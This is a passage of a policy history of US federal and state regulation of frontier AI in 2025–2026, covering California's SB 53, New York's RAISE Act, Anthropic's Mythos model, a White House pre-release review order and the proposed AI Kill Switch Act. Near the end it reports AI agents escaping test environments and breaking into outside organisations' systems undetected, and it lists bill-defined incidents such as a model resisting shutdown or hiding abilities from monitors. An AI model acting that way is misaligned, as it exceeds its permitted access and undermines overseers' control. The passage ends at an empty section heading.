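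### The administration's change of direction

The administration had settled its approach before either decision. On February 11, Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that heavy regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration.

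Twelve days after Anthropic's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre would defend American companies against what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described the change as a shift towards national security and deregulation.

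Despite its new name, CAISI was still responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" could have excluded a danger that a company merely could not rule out, but the list included biosecurity.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, six days after the launch of ChatGPT agent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reproduced much of the text with comments in its *Noteworthy* (2025). The plan presented AI as a race that the United States had to win. It recommended removing federal rules that slowed AI development, supporting models with freely available weights, and limiting AI-related funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective.

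It also included a section on dangerous capabilities. CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and federal agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to do such work. According to the text, the most powerful systems "may pose" chemical, biological and cyber dangers in the near future. By then, two leading developers had put safeguards in place because AI systems might already pose the biological danger.

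On biosecurity, the plan concentrated on companies that make DNA to order, since an attacker might need their products. It recommended requiring all institutions that receive federal research money to use suppliers that check both orders and customers, and enforcing this requirement rather than relying on promises to comply. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The administration was willing to impose a binding rule on scientists who buy DNA, rather than on AI developers.

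Much of this continued earlier policy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted in a guide to the plan that the provision on model testing resembled one in Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. The new Republican administration kept voluntary testing for weapons risks but dropped the reporting duty. CNAS researcher Caleb Withers said it had initially been unclear whether the institute would survive.

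### How officials responded to the two decisions

Neither decision led to a new federal duty on AI developers in 2025. By coincidence, on the day Anthropic announced its safeguards, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

Two weeks later, two House Science subcommittees held a joint hearing on biotechnology (House Science Committee Democrats, *Pursuing the Golden Age of Innovation*, 2025). The witnesses included the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy. *House Hearing Explores the Future of Biotech* (Kuo, 2025) reports that the committee's chair, Brian Babin, described biotechnology as a source of economic strength, public health and national security. Later in June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark testified at a House hearing on AI competition with China, where some members asked about losing control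 of advanced systems.

CAISI and the Action Plan each named biological risk soon after a company decision, but the timing does not establish a connection. Trump had ordered the plan in January, and nobody could have drafted it in the six days after OpenAI's launch. In early May, before Anthropic's announcement, he had also signed an order on the safety of biological research that included checks on DNA orders. The administration was already interested in biosecurity, partly because of arguments about the origin of COVID-19.

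In late September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 Senate hearing with Altman, introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. If passed, it would have brought the United States to at least level 4.

A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biosecurity on December 17, nearly seven months after the Opus 4 decision. Jassi Pannu (2025), a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told members in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that companies could report their safety tests to CAISI but that no federal law required it. Pannu asked Congress to give CAISI more resources to track the biological abilities of chatbots and AI agents, and authority to define which specialised biology models were dangerous. Developers often released such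 models without basic safety checks. Pannu also wanted a law on checking DNA orders, limits on access to the riskiest biological data, and laboratory safety rules that covered AI-designed organisms.

The members' questions were broader. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, Republicans asked about early signs of misuse, Trump's May order and using AI for defence. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Yvette Clarke (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, blamed the administration for leaving the country less prepared for a pandemic, whether from a natural virus or one created by AI. Both parties accepted that the danger was worth discussing, but Clarke's criticism was mainly about public health.

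The federal government therefore imposed few new duties on the companies in response. There were also hearings and voluntary testing, but most of that had other causes.

### Why the disclosures had so little effect in Washington

The lack of victims probably mattered a great deal, since Congress was evidently able to question an AI company quickly when there were grieving families to hear from. In the same months, it paid close attention to OpenAI over a different danger, after families had sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who used chatbots. Parents testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee, sent OpenAI a list of questions that began with whether it checked users' ages, and set a deadline of October 15 (Senate HELP Committee, 2025).

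The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are an earlier example. According to Fortune (2026), Congress then used the PATRIOT Act to make it easier to prosecute people who possessed dangerous agents. The example is imperfect because the law was mainly a reaction to the September 11 attacks a few weeks before.

Technical language is a less convincing explanation. Although most people don't know what "ASL-3" means and "we could not rule it out" makes an awkward headline, journalists immediately put the warnings in plain terms. Fortune (2025) reported the day after OpenAI's launch that the product might make it easier to "build a biological weapon", and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* went through the test results for readers who follow AI policy. An interested official could have understood the warning. The uncertainty behind the language was a more serious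 obstacle, since each company had published some evidence that its model was not yet dangerous. Later independent experiments with novices also gave mixed results.

Each company also announced the danger and its safeguards together. An official who read either announcement would have learned that the problem was already being handled, and would have had no delay or refusal to object to. This probably reduced the pressure to act, though the effect is hard to test because neither company announced a threshold crossing without safeguards. But the safeguards covered only these two companies' products, and any competitor could legally have released an equally capable model with weaker protection.

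The change of administration best explains the absence of binding rules. The Biden administration required developers to report their tests before any leading company had treated a model as having crossed its main biology threshold, but the Trump administration required nothing even after two companies had done so. If evidence of danger had been the main influence, federal requirements would have become stricter. The Trump administration objected specifically to regulating AI developers, since it kept model testing and proposed enforceable checks on DNA orders.

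### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

State legislators had the same evidence and were freer to act on it. In June 2025, the experts Newsom had enlisted after vetoing SB 1047 published their final report. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and cited the companies' own accounts of growing capability as evidence that the danger had increased since the veto. In July, Scott Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53, a narrower bill he had introduced at the start of the year. Newsom signed it on September 29, one year after the veto.

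SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

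Wiener left the most contentious parts of SB 1047 out of SB 53, including annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic supported the new bill, while the state Chamber of Commerce remained opposed. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and rates level 3.

The law makes a developer's promises enforceable but lets the developer decide what to promise. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the developer raises a threshold, the state has no power under the law to restore the old one.

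Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025, before Anthropic's decision, so the decision cannot have prompted the bill. The legislature passed it on June 12, three weeks after the decision. The version that legislators passed would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

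Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text based on SB 53. The changes removed the release ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The duties are scheduled to begin on January 1, 2027. An industry-funded political group later spent heavily against Bores when he ran for Congress.

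In both states, a Democratic governor removed or rejected a power to stop dangerous releases but accepted disclosure requirements. The company decisions of 2025 probably helped these requirements pass by making it easier to argue that the danger was real, but the sponsors had been working on their bills before either company acted. This fits Kingdon's account, in which new evidence helps a proposal that already has an advocate. SB 53 was also easier to pass because it mostly required large developers to do what they had already promised.

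### The attempt to override state laws

Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with fifty different sets of AI rules and that delays would help China. Opponents replied that Congress had no national rules to replace the state ones.

The House passed the moratorium in May. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal money. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew her support because she thought it would still endanger children and musicians. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

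That number exaggerates the opposition. Once the compromise had failed, supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, had little reason to defend it and voted with the majority. The coalition against it was still unusually broad and included Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties. Most argued for child safety, consumer protection and states' rights. Biological weapons had little to do with their opposition, but the vote left states free to enact SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

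The administration then proposed in its Action Plan to use federal funding, which CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri interpreted as a way to get a similar effect without the moratorium. In late 2025, Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones within 90 days. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also requested a draft federal law to replace state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An earlier draft of the order had criticised California's new law as based on speculation about catastrophic risk, but the signed version named only a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.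 Hochul signed the RAISE Act a little over a week later.

The order could not cancel either law. To override a state statute, a president needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The argument that state AI laws unlawfully burden trade between states is also uncertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states, because it applied equally to producers inside and outside California. SB 53 also applies equally to developers inside and outside the state.

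The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. In March the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law that would stop states from regulating AI development, leave many of their child-protection and consumer laws in place, and create no new federal regulator. The law would have removed the main state duties on frontier developers without replacing them with federal ones.

Trump took a partial step towards a national system in June 2026 by signing an order on reviewing frontier models before release. But the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) described it in August as a voluntary framework, and Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. Replacing SB 53 with this framework would reduce a level 3 duty to a level 2 promise, because companies can leave a voluntary programme.

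## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos and the White House order on reviewing models before release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eight weeks later, President Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order, signed his own order on government review of frontier models before release.

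### What Anthropic disclosed

In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human direction and developed ways to exploit many. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem. The programmers who maintain the software had already fixed both, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

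Anthropic limited access because attackers and defenders could both use the model's ability to find flaws. Many flaws had gone unnoticed for years because few people had the skill to find them, and a public release would have given that skill to anyone with an account. The company expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to catch up before long, so holding the model back could only delay the danger.

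Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for using the delay. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to publish its findings within 90 days. It hoped to release models this capable more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. By October it was offering such models to vetted security professionals at three levels of access.

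In February, Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from the capability thresholds in its safety framework, so no cyber threshold required it to withhold the model. It made the decision case by case, and a competitor with an equally capable model could have decided differently.

### The company's dispute with the Pentagon

When Anthropic made the announcement, the Trump administration was trying to stop the federal government from using its products. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal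 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier it considers vulnerable to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

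Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In late March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider government ban. But on April 8, the day after the Mythos announcement, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Together, MeriTalk explained, the rulings excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

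The two courts later reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair process, and broken the statute the government relied on. She reasoned that officials would not have been discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in sensitive work if they really feared that the company would sabotage its software. That inference isn't conclusive, because an agency can experiment with a product under close supervision while distrusting its maker. Hegseth's threat to declare Anthropic essential to national security is harder to reconcile with such distrust.

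Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) pointed out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that Lin's judgment cancelled one designation but left the other in place. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the remaining designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Newsday. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November it was still waiting for an answer.

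### April and May: access, meetings and plans for a review

Anthropic discussed Mythos with US officials before the public learned of it. Federal agencies soon asked for access, including some that Trump had told to stop using Anthropic's products six weeks earlier. On April 17 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. White House officials later objected, according to press reports, when Anthropic proposed giving more companies access, although no law gave them a say in who could use the model.

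The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, used the model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, describes the agency's use of Mythos as experimental. The NSA was testing the defences of US military networks and the model's ability to find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was defending the designation in court while the agency experimented with Anthropic's model.

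By May 4, officials were considering an executive order on testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a related security framework, under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Two people cited in the article described the framework as fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before Mythos. On May 5, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public.

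Mythos therefore seems to have sped up a process that was already under way. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* similarly reports that the model alarmed Trump's technology advisers and that the push for oversight accelerated. Officials still disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department had CAISI, but Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) found signs that the White House preferred the intelligence agencies.

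### The cancelled signing

Trump planned to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony at the last minute. The draft, which Gizmodo obtained, would have let developers give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release, and it stressed that the arrangement was voluntary.

SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and that several prominent technology executives had objected. The evidence about who they were is thin. Tech Jack Solutions, a small website crediting CBS News and Axios, said that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had lobbied the president directly. The White House did not confirm this.

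The lobbying, whoever did it, changed the order less than accounts of a "scaled-back" version suggest. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the draft and the final text. The maximum period of government access for testing fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and the White House added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. The review was already voluntary in the draft.

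Trump signed the new version of the order in private on June 2, after weeks of conflict inside the White House, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

### What the order asks of developers

Much of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

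The order's third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They would also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate".

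The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

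The order's text sets the 30 days before release to trusted partners, not before public release as many news reports said, so the government could have a model for considerably longer before the public can use it. The framework calls for access to the model, but the order does not call for training plans or the developer's own safety tests, and it sets no penalty for companies that do not take part. It also expressly rules out using the section to create compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

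| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
| How a model qualified | Training compute above a published threshold, until officials set permanent criteria | The NSA director's decision, using a classified test |
| What developers did | Had to report training, security measures and test results | May give the government access to the model |
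| Lead agency | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and the civilian cyber agency |
| Response level | 3 | 2 |

One technical advantage of Trump's order is that it relies on a test of what a model can do, which should track the danger more closely than training compute does, for the reasons that made compute a poor guide by 2024. But the order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had been applying stronger biology safeguards for a year.

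The order did not mention CAISI, the body with the most experience of testing such models. Later in June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the administration about the reported halt.

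### Export controls and the launch of GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the version open to the public, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. In practice, the general public lost access, presumably because a public service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

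OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it launched the model on June 26 to only a small group of partners, and it told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the social media post in which Sam Altman announced the change as "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

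OpenAI's delay was formally voluntary and rates level 2. The export controls rate level 5 because their effect was to take a model off the market. The government did this 66 days after the Mythos announcement, using a general export law that Congress had not written for reviewing AI models. The administration had ruled out licensing in early June, and before the middle of the month it was using a stronger power than any in Biden's order.

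### How the review worked from August

The White House announced on August 3 that officials had finished the framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff reviewed the final version with companies the next day. They did not publish it, although the order classified only the test and the threshold.

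Most of what is known about the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they described a covered model as one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two. The government would keep models in high-security environments, limit who could use them and log every user. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to hand over versions close to their planned releases.

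The framework left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a serious gap. A developer who discovers a danger after release can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one, so review before release should matter most for open-weight models.

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies at the meetings were relying largely on memory of the rules, because officials had not let them scan or photograph the document. They still did not know exactly whom to contact, who would review a model or which models counted as frontier models. One person summarised the government's definition as "you know what I mean". The document also had no process for publicly reporting incidents, which became an issue after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems that summer.

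Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on August 27 that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model under the framework, and Defense One found that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework document was still unpublished on October 13, two weeks after the White House and leading companies signed a wider accord. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the government reviewed, what it found, or whether any developer changed a release because of it.

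### Too weak or too strong

Some critics thought the order did too little. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praised the government test as a better foundation for review than Biden's order, but objected that Trump had not used it to make review compulsory. A voluntary review offers little protection against the developer most likely to cause harm, since a careless company can decline to take part.

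Just Security, a law and policy journal, answered that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked any other attempt. That is a good reason not to require permits, but a weaker reason to require nothing, because Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers, and Hegseth had been ready to use the same law against Anthropic in February.

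Others feared that the order would become compulsory in practice. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, wrote on X that developers could decline to share a model but could not refuse the NSA's label, or see and contest the test behind it (Breaking Defense, June 2026). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a government able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, including over what models may output.

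The export controls made this argument much more persuasive. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, concluded on June 26 that the voluntary programme had become compulsory preapproval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion, arguing that OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 knowing what had just happened to Anthropic, and that a president could use the same secret process to help a favoured company or political party. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also objected to the secrecy. Nolan (2026) reported complaints from smaller developers that Washington might be deciding in private who got a head start.

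King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) noted that the White House denied it was overseeing models at all, and the order's ban on licensing supports that reading of the text. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, since developers could train their models to do well on a published test and attackers could learn what worried the government. These reasons do not explain why the definitions and procedures are also secret.

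Fears of compulsion turned out to be better founded than the order's wording suggested, but they do not refute the first criticism. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the administration now has strong reasons to cooperate, but the public has no assurance that anyone will test a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepted that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and wanted Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review. Such a law would address both problems if it also required testing.

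### Why a cyber capability moved the administration

Trump signed the order 56 days after Anthropic's announcement, far sooner than Biden acted after the launch of ChatGPT. The biology decisions of 2025 led to no such order. But the administration needed more than 56 days. Officials knew about Mythos before April 7, some of the planning may have begun earlier still, and the framework was not ready until August 1, 116 days after the announcement. The order also came quickly partly because it demanded little, since a president can create a voluntary programme without a new law or a long rule-making process.

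Mythos had harmed no one when Trump signed the order, and there were also no victims when the administration made its decisions on biology. A lack of casualties therefore cannot explain why the administration responded so differently to the two.

The evidence was stronger than it had been for the biology warnings, because engineers at other companies could examine the flaws Mythos found, confirm them and fix them. Officials also had more reason to take the warning seriously because Anthropic withheld the model and gave up some sales, instead of releasing it with new safeguards as it had with Opus 4.

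Officials also had a direct interest in the ability. The affected operating systems and browsers run on government computers. JPMorganChase being a partner suggests that banks felt exposed too, which may be why the order gave the Treasury a leading role. The NSA could use the model to protect American networks and to look for weaknesses in foreign ones, whereas no agency could lawfully use a biological weapon. Another directive in June required defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, according to Defense One.

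This interest probably mattered more than the quality of the evidence. The order covered only cyber capabilities and gave the final decision to an agency that wanted to use the models. If better evidence had made officials more worried about dangerous models in general, they would have had good reason to include biology, as Biden had.

The administration could also describe the programme as national security work, which it had never opposed. Its 2025 Action Plan had already called for the government to test frontier models for cyber risks, so officials had a proposal ready when Mythos appeared, much as Kingdon's account would predict. They then moved the work from a standards body to an intelligence agency. Baumgartner and Jones associate moves of this kind with abrupt changes in policy, and the export controls followed within two weeks.

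## July to October 2026: AI agents break into outside systems and Congress reacts

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had left the closed environments where the companies were testing the agents' hacking skills. The agents had entered the systems of at least four other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

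Nobody was hurt, and the known losses were small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, lists a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials among the things the intruder reached. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, but had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. It reported the break-in to the police without knowing whose agent was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on July 21 OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

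The news about its competitor led Anthropic to search its own test records. It found three more break-ins in over 141,000 test runs and announced them on July 30, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations, which it did not name, had noticed the break-ins at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. The public therefore learned of the first break-in from the victim, and of the other three only because news of the first had prompted a search.

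### A test of the focusing-event theory

The July incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than any earlier event in frontier AI. They were sudden and unusual, and Congress learned of them at about the same time as the public. They did little damage, but a near miss can qualify. If Birkland's theory applies to AI, attention in Congress should have jumped after July 21.

| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Event |
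|---|---|---|
| July 21 | 0 | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on AI agents |
| July 23 | 2 | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| August 10 | 20 | House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| September 15 | 56 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal are pressing for a vote on their testing bill |
| September 29 | 70 | An advocacy group sues OpenAI |
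| September 30 | 71 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" |
| October 1 | 72 | Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a liability bill |
| October 7 | 78 | Representative Lori Trahan announces a separate liability bill |

Attention jumped after the Hugging Face break-in, but the first two bills were not written in response to it. Warner had released a draft of his bill on June 29, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), though he cited the break-in when he introduced it. Judging by its full title, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, the bill was mainly about something other than break-ins. The published text of the kill switch bill is date-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face told anyone outside the company about the break-in.

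Other proposals already existed too. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Moran had introduced a bill in late June to make developers report safety incidents. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had unveiled a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, less than two months before the kill switch bill. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes lawmakers as already "on edge" about frontier models' hacking abilities. The speed of the first response therefore supports Kingdon's account more than Birkland's.

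The causes of September's events are harder to identify. Early that month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) credits those warnings with reviving several of the proposals. By the end of September, AI companies had also disclosed that their models had hacked government websites. The hearing came after all of this, so it can't be attributed to the July incidents alone.

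### The kill switch bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could update these definitions every year.

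A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
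- a model hides an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

If the homeland security secretary decided that one of these had happened, he or she could order the company to restrict or shut down the system, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could take its case to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of fines at the higher rate would equal a year's covered revenue.

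The bill would take the United States to level 5. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents it as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in and to the Commerce Department's awkward use of export law against two Anthropic models in June. It is doubtful that the bill's text would have dealt with either problem.

All four kinds of incident in the bill exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI would therefore have had a reasonable argument that it owed no report. The government could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The drafters probably wrote the exclusion this way because, as the date stamp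 shows, they did not yet know about the break-in, which later became their main example.

In the June case, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A weakness that researchers find is not a covered incident either. The secretary could act only after something had gone wrong, while the Commerce Department had acted because something might go wrong.

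A shutdown switch is also useful only if someone knows when to use it. Anthropic discovered its agents' break-ins by reading old records, after the agents had finished. The bill would do little about open-weight models, since a company cannot switch off downloaded copies.

Congress could fix these faults by amending the text, and the basic requirement is modest. Five advocacy groups supported the bill, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Foreign governments, however, were worried that Washington could cut off models they relied on, and the bill would write such a power into law. POLITICO notes that the day before Lieu and Moran introduced it, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology.

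Lieu said on August 6 that he wanted the bill passed by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It has not become law. If the House and Senate do not both pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Letters from the House and a lawsuit in California

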